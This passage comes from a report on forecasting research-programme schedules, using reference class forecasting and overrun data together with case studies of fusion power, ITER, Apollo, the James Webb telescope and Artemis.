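| Honest error | Rejected proposals are also too short, and private estimates match published ones | Lengthen the schedule by the overruns of similar past projects |
| Selection | Rejected proposals are longer, and all the proposals together are about right | Move the winning estimate towards the average |
| Misrepresentation | Private estimates are longer than published ones | Get estimates from people who gain nothing from approval |

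More than one cause can operate at once. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, suggests that optimism explains more where political pressure is low, and misrepresentation more where it is high. But competition for money is a poor way to detect lies. Roads overran by 20% on average and rail by 45%. Most American highway money goes to states by formula, whereas rail projects more often have to win a vote or a grant. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated in 2002 that road planners had less reason to mislead, but weaker competition also selects less strongly for optimists, so the same gap could appear among honest planners. A schedule that shrinks just before an application, with no change in the plan or the staff, is more suspicious, although the team may still have a good explanation.

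To correct for selection, a funder can use Bayes' rule to combine the winning estimate with what it knows about similar programmes. Suppose it believes that such programmes typically take 20 years, and that their true lengths vary by the same factor as the errors in the estimates, with σ = 0.5 for both. The winning estimate and the typical length then deserve equal weight, and on a logarithmic scale the average of 9.3 and 20 years is

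√(9.3 × 20) ≈ 13.6 years

The answer moves close to 20 if the true lengths hardly vary, and stays nearer 9.3 if they vary a great deal. The funder doesn't need to know how many proposals lost. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probabilities. They can come from past projects or from the full set of proposals. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) considers, among other remedies, a hierarchical Bayesian model, which can estimate the average and the spread from those proposals.

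The best correction depends on what the funder wants to achieve, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomised experiments. Adding the same percentage to every schedule gives a more realistic budget for the whole set of programmes, but doesn't change their ranking, so the funder picks the same one. According to Eliasson and Fosgerau, reacting to disappointment by demanding even better proposals makes the bias worse. They found that selection is still worthwhile because the chosen projects, though they do worse than promised, do better on average than projects picked at random.

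Misrepresentation calls for different measures, because applicants can adapt to a correction. An applicant who knows the funder will add 50% to every schedule can cancel the increase by first taking a third off. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed penalising consistent or foreseeable errors and bringing in private investors who would lose their own money if a project went wrong. In research, penalties for lateness alone would also punish honest teams that took on hard problems. A funder could instead collect sealed estimates from individual team members before the proposal is written, and ask the team to explain any large difference from the published date.

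## Correcting a plan with data from past projects

Sealed estimates, even if they are honest, still come from people thinking about their own project. Reference class forecasting instead corrects a plan using the distribution of overruns in comparable finished projects. Kahneman and Tversky came up with the idea, and Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned it into a procedure for British transport planners in 2004. Its first practical use was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

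### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for its members to resemble the plan. The infusion-pump team from the first section chose finished projects that had built comparable tools. It is safest to write down the rule for membership before looking at any durations, because anyone can find a reason why a disastrous project was not comparable.

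The next step is to collect planned and actual durations, measured between the same two events. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) measures from approval of the business case to opening day. It also removes contingency, the allowance for things going wrong, from cost estimates. Contingency should be removed from schedule estimates too, or the correction will allow for the same delays twice.

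Sorting the schedule ratios gives the distribution. For the pump team's ten projects, the durations behind the ratios might look like this:

| Planned years | Actual years | Schedule ratio | Projects that finished within this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 30% |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 40% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 60% |
| 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 70% |
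| 6 | 12 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 5 | 13 | 2.6 | 90% |
| 3 | 12 | 4.0 | 100% |

The team then decides how sure it wants to be and multiplies the planned duration by the matching correction, 1.5 for even odds or 2.0 for 80% certainty. For the eight-year plan, this gives a P50 of 12 years and a P80 of 16 years, as in the first section.

Finally, the forecaster adjusts for real differences between the plan and the class. This step can undo the earlier ones, because every team can name something special about its project. A difference should count only if the projects in the class that shared it had smaller overruns. Suppose the pump team will start from an existing proof tool and wants credit for that. Five of the ten projects did the same, and their ratios were 1.0, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.6, so the median is still 1.5. Those teams had presumably counted on the existing tool when they set their schedules,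 so their plans already included the time it saved.

The British report made similar checks with statistical tests. Transport projects planned to take ten years overran their costs by 30%, compared with 13% for three-year projects. But the trend was no longer statistically significant after allowing for project type, so the report did not split its classes by length.

Ten projects make a very small reference class. The range from the third-lowest ratio to the third-highest, 1.1 to 2.0, puts the P50 anywhere between nine and sixteen years. If the ten are a random sample of all such projects, there is about an 11% chance that the true median lies outside that range, and a similar chance that the true P80 is above the highest of the ten ratios. By the standard in the UK government report, fewer than 20 projects is too few and 20 to 30 is enough.

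### Overruns by type of project

Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy behind the British report, now holds Flyvbjerg's database. The table gives overruns from the database as percentages of the plan, so a schedule overrun of 20% means a ratio of 1.2. The means exclude the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

| Type | Schedule: projects | Median | Mean | P80 | Cost: projects | Median | Mean | P80 |
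|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 133 | 20% | 28% | 61% | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 20% | 57% | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 17% | 40% | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 32% | 68% | 149 | 13% | 44% | 84% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |
| Rail vehicles | 20 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 20 | 30% | 35% | 64% |

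In most of these classes, the typical project finishes on time or slightly late, but one in five takes at least 40% longer than planned. Large energy projects do worse. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average delays of 45% for dams in one study and 74% for hydroelectric projects in another. Nuclear power stations take 65% longer than planned on average, according to a passage from Flyvbjerg's 2023 book included in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*.

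*Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, gives a more dramatic figure from that book, that 91.5% of projects finish over budget, late or both. This is hard to reconcile with the British report, in which about four in ten IT projects went over budget and five in ten finished late. At most about nine in ten could have had either problem, and the share was probably lower because projects that overspend usually finish late as well.

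All the projects in the table had reached the final business case, with a design and a budget. The consultants also published corrections for two earlier stages of planning. The median corrections barely differ between stages, but the P80 for railway costs is 121% at the first outline and 60% at the final business case. The early figures are probably rougher than they look. For all six project types in the table, the P80 for cost is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the first outline than at the final business case, which suggests that the consultants applied one general adjustment instead of measuring each type separately.

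### Fat tails and misleading averages

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, measured the tails for 4,677 IT projects with known cost overruns and 962 with known schedule overruns. They found that large overruns followed a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given ratio of actual to planned falls by the same factor each time the ratio doubles. That factor was about 2.5 for costs and 4.9 for schedules. By their fitted curve, about 24% of projects that finished more than 8% late took more than twice as long as planned, and 5% took more than four times as long.

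Schedules therefore have a thinner tail than costs, though its exact shape is uncertain. The researchers tested the power law against a log-normal curve for costs but not for schedules. They also cite an earlier study by Little of 106 software projects at one company. Little found that the projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and that a log-normal curve fitted the ratios of actual to estimated time.

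In a class of projects with a fat tail, a few projects can determine the average. The median IT project in the 2022 data cost exactly what its planners expected, but the mean ratio of actual to expected cost was 1.8. The worst case was a small job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. It alone raised the average overrun of all 4,677 projects by six percentage points.

The same thing would happen to the pump team's schedule. Its ten ratios have a mean of 1.78, which would turn eight years into about 14. If the worst project had taken 20 times as long as planned instead of four, the mean would rise to 3.38 and the forecast to 27 years, although the other nine ratios would all be well below 3.38. The P50 and P80 wouldn't change.

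How much this matters depends on the type of project. According to the Lowy Institute, Flyvbjerg's 2023 book puts solar, wind and roads among the types with the fewest extreme cost overruns, and nuclear power, the Olympic Games, IT, hydropower and defence among those with the most. For a solar farm, adding the average overrun to the plan is a reasonable correction. The Olympics overran their budgets by 157% on average and dams by 96%, but when extreme overruns are this common, an average can be too high for most projects and far too low for a few. A funder still needs an average to budget for many projects at once. The British consultants recommend a trimmed average for economic appraisals, but trimming removes the projects most likely to exhaust the budget.

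Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that connections between components produce the tail. They simulated an IT project with 300 components, of which about half had no connections, one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component overran and the problem spread to everything that depended on it. The largest total costs followed a power law with an exponent similar to the one in the real data. However, the researchers chose to include the two highly connected components and took the largest possible overrun from their own data, so connections are only a possible cause.

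If they are right, that would help explain why solar power does well, since one faulty panel doesn't hold up thousands of others. It might also explain the thinner tail for schedules. When ten components run a year late at the same time, the project pays for ten extra years of work but may finish only one year late. But if every later result in a research programme depends on one early theorem, a delay in proving that theorem delays them all.

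### How accurate the corrected forecasts have been

The best-known test of reference class forecasting, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), studied 107 large transport projects. Of these, 39 were British and were approved after the government made the method mandatory in 2003. They overran their budgets by 5% on average, compared with 38% for 50 older public projects in a 2002 Treasury study. The other 68 were American and used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws possible costs at random from ranges that planners set. The British budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being sufficient, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. The American budgets were meant to have a 70% chance, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them.

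The American comparison is more convincing because it covers similar projects from the same years, whereas the older British projects came from a different study and were not all transport projects. Park also left out cancelled projects. Part of the fall from 38% to 5% comes from larger budgets, which is a success for a forecasting method but doesn't mean that anyone built more cheaply.

As with Buehler's students, correcting the average did little to improve individual forecasts. The British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

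Park's study also doesn't cover schedules, because the Department for Transport applied the method only to costs. There is less evidence on time. The UK government report describes a study by Batselier and Vanhoucke of 56 construction projects, in which reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration better than two standard methods. It did best when the class contained only projects from the same company. In another study, a researcher used data from ten British offshore wind farms to recommend extending the schedule by 30% for a 60% chance of finishing on time. The consultants who summarised these studies have a stake in the method, because they hold the data it needs.

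Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with some clear failures. In a long study of a Danish public megaproject, the method did not improve the cost estimates. In Iceland, a researcher saw no urgent need for it because road estimates were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the corrections would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. The review also cites a 2017 survey that found no statistically validated research on the method outside engineering projects, so using it for basic research depends on an analogy with engineering.

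### Choosing a class for research

A tunnel has a design before anyone approves it and is finished the day traffic goes through, so its planned and actual durations refer to the same project. A research team may drop a goal, add one or declare success by an easier criterion, and its schedule ratio then compares two different projects. Flyvbjerg warned that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He thought the method particularly useful for projects that are new to the people running them but rely on well-known technology, whereas in alignment moonshots the technology is new too.

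One answer is to choose projects by how new and complex they are instead of by industry. A paper in Cantarelli's review on the cost of fusion power stations recommends this because nobody has built such a station. But each extra requirement leaves fewer projects to compare with. In a study of 52 projects, forecasts based on more similar projects were more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects qualified.

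American weapons programmes are closer to research than road projects are, because they often depend on technology that nobody has yet made work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews them every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programmes. The 43 that have delivered a usable system took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from their official start. Another 17 now expect to take 149 months. That figure will probably grow, because some of these 17 programmes have delayed important tests without moving the delivery date.

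These figures are durations, not schedule ratios, so they help only if the new plan resembles a weapons programme in scale. The 11-year average also covers only programmes that delivered, so it leaves out the control system for new GPS satellites, which an Air Force official recommended cancelling after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

The review's evidence on immature technology may be its most useful part for research. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered a fast track that should take five years, 18 of them with immature technology. Eight of those 18 are still on the fast track, and in seven the technology is still immature. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years, although it was also a new version of an existing aircraft. GAO wants programmes to develop immature technology separately before they join the fast track. If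 they do, future programmes will look faster partly because their measured time will exclude that work.

Defence planners make little use of reference class forecasting. *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026) says this is because comparable programmes are hard to find in large, unstructured records, and proposes using AI to search those records.

The choice of class can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The table shows what happens to an eight-year plan.

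| Class | Projects | P50 in years | P80 in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Roads | 340 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| Railways | 133 | 9.6 | 12.9 |
| IT worldwide | 1,318 | 8.0 | 12.6 |
| IT in the UK | 36 | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| The pump team's ten hypothetical projects | 10 | 12.0 | 16.0 |

Using British instead of worldwide IT projects adds four years to the P50 and almost seven to the P80. The worldwide class is far larger, but the British one meets the consultants' minimum of 20 projects. The consultants tested whether British roads, railways and bridges differed from those elsewhere, but reported no such test for IT. A pump team could therefore defend using the worldwide figures, and a critic could defend using the British ones.

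A forecaster who can't decide between the two classes can weight them equally. If the ratios in both follow log-normal distributions that match the medians and P80s in the table, the combined P50 is 9.8 years and the combined P80 is 16.1 years. Different weights would give different estimates, so the forecaster should publish the weights with the result.

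## Fusion research: published dates and results

Most projects in those reference classes used technology that already worked. Fusion power is closer to an alignment moonshot because the field's founders didn't know whether it was possible. Researchers have been publishing dates for it since the 1950s. A fusion reactor would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than went into heating it.

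### Is fusion always thirty years away?

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference on atomic energy that someone would find a way to control fusion within twenty years. Others thought fusion was only a few years away, but according to Hackaday's *Fueling Up for Fusion* (2021), that belief ended when the Z-pinch, a device that squeezes the fuel with an electric current, proved unworkable.

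Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, offers a different version of the saying, based on 60 years in the field. When the research programmes were ten years old, people told him that the reactor was ten years away, and after twenty years it was twenty years away. This fits the American plan of 1976, when the programme was about 25 years old and the planned demonstration plant was 22 years away. Later forecasts fit less well. In a 2005 history of the programme, Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind that plan, gave 2025 as the target date. The programme was by then about 54 years old, but the plant was 20 years away. Its target date had moved from 1998 to 2025, a delay of 27 years over a period of 29 years.

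Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected statements from 45 publications dated 1985 to 2022 for *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023). They fitted a curve to the expected wait for a first demonstration plant. Adding the wait in a given year to that year gives the date researchers expected at the time.

| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | 2031 |
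| 2013 | 27.8 years | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | 2041 |

On these figures, the forecast date moved back by 29 years between 1993 and 2013, faster than time was passing, and then stopped moving. But the data are poor. About a dozen of the publications only repeat some form of the joke, and Takeda and colleagues counted one of them as a forecast of 50 years even though it mentions the idea that fusion is always 50 years away in order to reject it. The figures for demonstration plants are somewhat better, because most of the jokes concern commercial plants, but one of those figures is the date of an experiment that will produce no electricity. A straight line through the forecasts showed no statistically significant trend for either kind of plant. Takeda is chief strategist at a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*.

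Serious forecasts have put fusion power anywhere from about ten to more than seventy years away, so the saying that it is always thirty years away is wrong about the number, though dates have repeatedly passed without a power plant. One author wrote in 2016 that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away. As of September 2026, no experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). A warning to Congress from GAO (1979) has held up better than most of the forecasts that gave dates. GAO said that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially viable, and that it would not solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems.

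### The 1976 plan and the money

People who defend the early forecasts often say that governments never paid for the programme the forecasts described. Their main evidence is the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gave a different date for each of five levels of effort, called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the demonstration plant starts.

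| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: steady research | Possibly never | Not given | Not given |
| II: moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV: accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V: maximum | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

The accelerated programme costs less in total than the moderate one because it has fewer years of laboratory running costs. Going faster raises the total cost only at the maximum pace.

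Actual spending soon fell below even Logic II. The American magnetic fusion budget peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. Logic II called for $413 million that year and Logic III for $648 million. For 1996, Congress provided 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The 1996 budget was roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, compared with $571 million in Logic II.

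The planners have a good defence. They made their dates conditional on funding and said that a programme without growth might never build a power plant. Congress then provided less money than that growth required. Their picture of the reactor was also reasonable. They expected it to need a current of about 10 million amperes in its fuel, and the largest experiment now under construction will use 15 million.

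But the defence doesn't show that a fully funded programme would have finished in 1998. The planners gave a range of 1995 to 2005 for Logic III, depending on the experimental results, and no date if the results were poor. They also had backup designs, including one based on magnetic mirrors that might have led to a plant by 2004, but researchers later largely gave up on those designs as a route to a power plant. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's effort in 1976, and no other country built a demonstration plant either, although other countries' programmes may also have been short of money.

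Even well-funded parts of the programme ran late. Planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981, but it didn't produce its first plasma, or electrically charged gas, until December 1982. (A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that holds plasma with magnets.) Counted from the plan, the reactor's schedule ratio was about 1.3, much like that of an ordinary construction project. Two larger projects, which governments funded for decades, better show the limits of what money can do.

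### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a capsule of fuel the size of a peppercorn. The government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Construction began in 1997 and took twelve years instead of the planned six or so, finishing in March 2009 rather than in about 2003.

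The laboratory then aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012, defining ignition as the fuel releasing more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Computer simulations had suggested that this was possible, but the real capsules collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones, and the yields were far too low. Researchers spent the next decade changing the capsules and the laser pulses. On 5 December 2022, the fuel released about three megajoules from a laser pulse of about two.

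| Stage | Planned | Actual | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the laser | 6 years | 12 years | 2.0 |
| From finished laser to ignition | 3.5 years | 13.7 years | 3.9 |

The physics took nearly four times as long as planned, compared with 2.0 times for the laser, even though the laser was by then finished and staffed. One project can't establish a general ratio, but the difference is what we would expect if building delays come from known kinds of tasks and scientific delays from not knowing what will work. Applying the laser's ratio to the ignition campaign would have predicted ignition in early 2016.

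The result also depends heavily on what counts as completion. Running the laser for that shot took about 300 megajoules, according to EnergyNow (2023), so the fuel released only about 1% of the energy the facility used. The experiment met the criterion the laboratory had set long before, but a power plant would need to release at least a hundred times as much energy for the same input.

### ITER

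ITER is a giant tokamak that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. It should produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating power, but no electricity. The idea dates from 1985. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. A 2010 plan moved it to 2019, and the project soon changed that to 2020, which TechSpot gives as the original date. The 2016 plan moved it to 2025, and the 2024 plan replaced it with a "start of research operations" in 2034. Each plan put the start nine or ten years ahead, and the expected date slipped by 18 years between 2006 and 2024.

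That comparison is a little unfair because the two milestones are different. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) describes the old first plasma as a brief test at less than 1% of full current, followed by years of installing the remaining parts. In 2034 the machine will already have most of those parts and will start 27 months of research. The change between the 2016 and 2024 plans therefore depends heavily on which milestone is compared.

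| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma, then start of research | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 | About none |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called the abandoned first plasma "symbolic" in *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. Dropping it may be sound engineering, but it had been the project's headline date for almost two decades. Deuterium–tritium fusion is a better milestone because ITER can't reach its goal of 500 megawatts without it. The 2010 plan scheduled it for about 2027, and the date is now 2039. If that date holds, the schedule ratio measured from 2010 is about 1.7.

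ITER attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, components that nobody had made before, quality problems that led to repairs, and planning that was too optimistic in places. Slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER manager, also list late deliveries, problems with the regulator and "unrealistic plans". The pandemic can't explain the nine years the project had already lost by 2016. Most of the other causes are construction problems, so the delays to date are little evidence of whether ITER's physics will work. Surprises like those that held up the ignition campaign for ten years could only begin at ITER after 2034.

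The cost is harder to follow than the dates because members mostly contribute components, and most of their governments don't have to publish what those cost. TechSpot puts the original budget at about $5 billion and the total by 2024 at more than $22 billion, not counting the further €5 billion Barabaschi requested. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Europe pays for almost half of construction, so either the usual total is much too low or the two figures cover different things.

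Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of ITER's nine main tokamak modules in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the last two. This is good evidence that the 2024 assembly schedule was realistic, but weaker evidence for the 2039 date, because most of the testing and all of the research are still to be done.

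### Private companies

Fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Most of them have aimed for the 2030s or later, so it is too early to judge their main promises. Helion, an American company, has aimed for much earlier dates, usually about three years away. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a critic's list of Helion's past dates. In 2014 its chief executive hoped that within three years the machine would produce more energy than it used, if the physics held. A 2018 article reported that Helion planned to break even in less than three years. In 2021 Helion said its next prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity in 2024.

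Lack of money may explain why Helion missed its early dates, because it has raised most of its $1.5 billion since 2021. It doesn't explain the change in Helion's aim for Polaris, which produced its first plasma in 2024, according to Helion's *Why we build*. Polaris has since fused deuterium and tritium at 150 million degrees, which Helion's *News & media* describes as a first for a private company. But Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that Helion has changed the machine's aim from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new aim while consuming far more electricity than it produced. Helion said the old term was poorly defined and had caused confusion, although other developers still use it.

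Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's approach can work. One argues that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. The other argues that the fuel's ions wouldn't stay much hotter than its electrons, which the design requires them to do. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than past estimates suggest. If the critics are right, more money won't bring the date closer, because the problem is the physics.

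Helion is already building a commercial plant, Orion, to supply Microsoft. Until recently Helion predicted on its website that Orion would produce electricity by 2028, but it now promises only "initial operations" that year, without saying what these are. A company official said in the summer of 2026 that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and Neuhauser gives 2029 or 2030 as the earliest date. The Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the plant also has to supply electricity by then, so Orion could meet its deadline before it has sold any power.

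## Space and genome programmes: which finished on time and why

Fusion researchers have missed their dates for seventy years, but Apollo and the Human Genome Project are famous for meeting theirs. American astronauts landed on the Moon five months before President Kennedy's deadline, and the genome project announced its completion two and a half years early. Both results depend on which date and which criterion people use. The James Webb Space Telescope and Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, show that schedules can slip badly even when nobody doubts the physics.

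### Apollo

On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. By then, the United States had sent one man into space, for fifteen minutes. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969.

Engineers already understood most of the science needed for a Moon landing in 1961. They could calculate the route from Newton's laws, rockets had been reaching orbit since 1957, and a Soviet probe had hit the Moon in 1959. They did not yet know, for example, whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit, whether astronauts could work after a week of weightlessness, or whether the lunar surface would support a lander. But they could settle each question with a single flight. Two Gemini capsules met in orbit in December 1965, and uncrewed probes landed safely on the Moon the following year.

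The hardest problems were in engineering. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun told Vice-President Johnson in April 1961 that a Moon landing needed a tenfold improvement in rocket performance. The F-1 engine, five of which lifted the Saturn V rocket, often tore itself apart because its flame was unstable. No theory could predict which design would burn steadily, so engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the flame steadied. This took years, but they could see after each test whether they were getting closer.

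Kennedy's deadline also included slack. Von Braun thought an all-out effort could succeed in 1967 or 1968, but NASA asked for the more cautious deadline of the end of the decade. Measured from Kennedy's speech, Apollo has a schedule ratio of 0.95 against the public deadline, but about 1.2 against a target of the end of 1967.

NASA's spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4% of federal spending, and then fell to $4.3 billion in 1969. The size of Apollo's cost overrun depends on the baseline. By most accounts, NASA's engineers estimated $10–12 billion, and James Webb, who ran the agency, gave Congress a figure of $20 billion. The final cost was about $25 billion, roughly a quarter more than Webb's figure and more than double the engineers' estimate. Wilson and Stelly, in *NASA JCL*, put Apollo's cost growth at 64%.

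The money let NASA develop everything at once. It ordered the guidance computer in 1961, before it had chosen a route to the Moon. When the engine that would lift astronauts off the Moon had problems, NASA paid a second company to develop a replacement for the faulty part, and then used the replacement. From 1963 it also planned to fly the Saturn V with all its stages live on the first launch, instead of testing them one at a time. A fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967 and delayed the first crewed flight to October 1968, but work on the rocket and the lander continued. If NASA had planned to do each step strictly in sequence, it would probably have missed the deadline because of the fire.

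### The James Webb telescope

The telescope named after NASA's cautious administrator launched 14 years after its first planned date. Its planned launch moved as follows.

| When NASA set the date | Planned launch |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 2007 |
| 2002 | 2010 |
| 2005 | 2013 |
| 2009 | June 2014 |
| 2011 | October 2018 |
| 2017 | Spring 2019 |
| March 2018 | May 2020 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 |
| 2020 | October 2021 |

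Webb launched on 25 December 2021, with a schedule ratio of about 2.4 measured from 1997. An independent panel in 2010 blamed budgeting and management more than technical trouble. NASA's approved budget left out work that project staff already knew was needed, and included too little reserve. NASA responded in 2011 with a new plan that raised the total cost from about $5 billion to $8.8 billion and allowed seven more years.

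The new plan failed for different reasons. A second board reported in 2018, and its chair, Tom Young, attributed the latest delay to human errors, embedded problems (faults that inspections and tests had not yet found), inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism, and the complexity of the system (Spaceflight Now, *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021*). Human errors alone cost about $600 million, according to Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay*. In one, fasteners came loose from the sunshield during a vibration test; in another, a solvent damaged the thruster valves. NASA (2018) accepted the board's date of March 2021 and put the total cost at $9.66 billion.

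Webb's ten new technologies had all passed NASA's maturity test by early 2007, so they don't explain the delays after 2009. The hard part was assembling everything without a mistake in a telescope that nobody could repair after launch. The project built only one telescope, so the team couldn't get faster by building more copies.

### Artemis in late 2026

In 2019 the American government told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than NASA had planned. By January 2024 the date had moved to September 2026, according to GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects*. NASA has since returned to roughly its original date. It now plans the first landing for early 2028 and a second for late that year, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026).

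Dates given for Artemis III before and after February 2026 refer to different missions. Artemis III was going to be the Moon landing, but that month NASA turned it into a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV. In the rehearsal, the Orion capsule will dock with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. The rehearsal is about three months late, and Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, reports that NASA's administrator described summer 2027 as the best case. In October NASA was still aiming for a landing in 2028 and had not chosen between the landers, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

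Orion carried a crew around the Moon in April 2026, three years after the date NASA had committed to in 2015, which gives it a schedule ratio of 1.4. The landers depend on less mature technology. SpaceX's plan relies on storing propellant in orbit and transferring it between spacecraft, which GAO found the company had not yet demonstrated as of May 2026. NASA also hopes to launch once a year after Artemis III, although almost three and a half years separated the first two missions. A landing in 2028 is possible, but NASA would have to keep to a pace it has not yet achieved.

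### NASA's other projects

The same GAO assessment covers 18 major NASA projects that are building and testing hardware. Their delays total 14 years, an average of about nine months each, but five projects account for almost all of that time.

| Project | Delay against original date |
|---|---|
| Solar electric thrusters | 4.1 years |
| Quiet supersonic aircraft | 3.8 years |
| Orion | 3.0 years |
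| Radar satellite built with India | 2.8 years |
| Roman Space Telescope | 0.6 years |
| Twelve other projects | None |
| Solar-wind probe | 0.3 years early |

Twelve of the 18 projects in the table have no delay, but none of the twelve has finished, so it is misleading that the typical project is on time. NASA has cancelled one of them, paused three, and is reviewing the schedule of another. Most of the rest have launch dates between late 2027 and 2029, so they have had little time to fall behind. Four of the 18 projects completed development during the review. One was three months early, and the other three were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late.

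Finished missions are a better guide. *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) compared the time to launch planned at the preliminary design review, when a team shows that its basic design can work, with the actual time. The median schedule overrun was 21% and the mean was 28%, while the worst mission took more than twice as long as planned. Cost overruns are also concentrated in a few projects. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 projects that had finished or were close to finishing. Thirty had kept their cost overruns below 15%, while three Artemis projects accounted for almost half the total overrun.

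GAO gives NASA the same warning about immature technology as it gives weapons planners. NASA grades a technology's readiness from 1, for an observed basic principle, to 9, for a system that has worked in space. Level 6 means a representative prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and GAO wants every critical technology to reach it by the preliminary design review. GAO reported that 63% of projects met this standard in 2014, up from 29% in 2010. The Strategist (2014) reports that the average launch delay fell from 11 months to 6.5 over the same period.

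The link between immature technology and delay looks weaker over a longer period. GAO reported that the average delay was back up to 13 months by 2019, although projects had not gone back to relying on immature technology. In 2024, nine of the 11 projects with critical technologies had met the standard for maturity. The exceptions were Roman and the power unit for Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon. Roman's last technology matured more than two years late, and NASA moved its committed launch from October 2026 to May 2027. But in July 2026 NASA was aiming to launch it that August, ahead of the original date. Gateway's power unit had no mature technologies at its review, and NASA has since paused the station, partly because of corrosion in a different module. Immature technology probably does cause delays, but projects with mature technology can also run late, as Webb did.

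### Schedules with a stated chance of success

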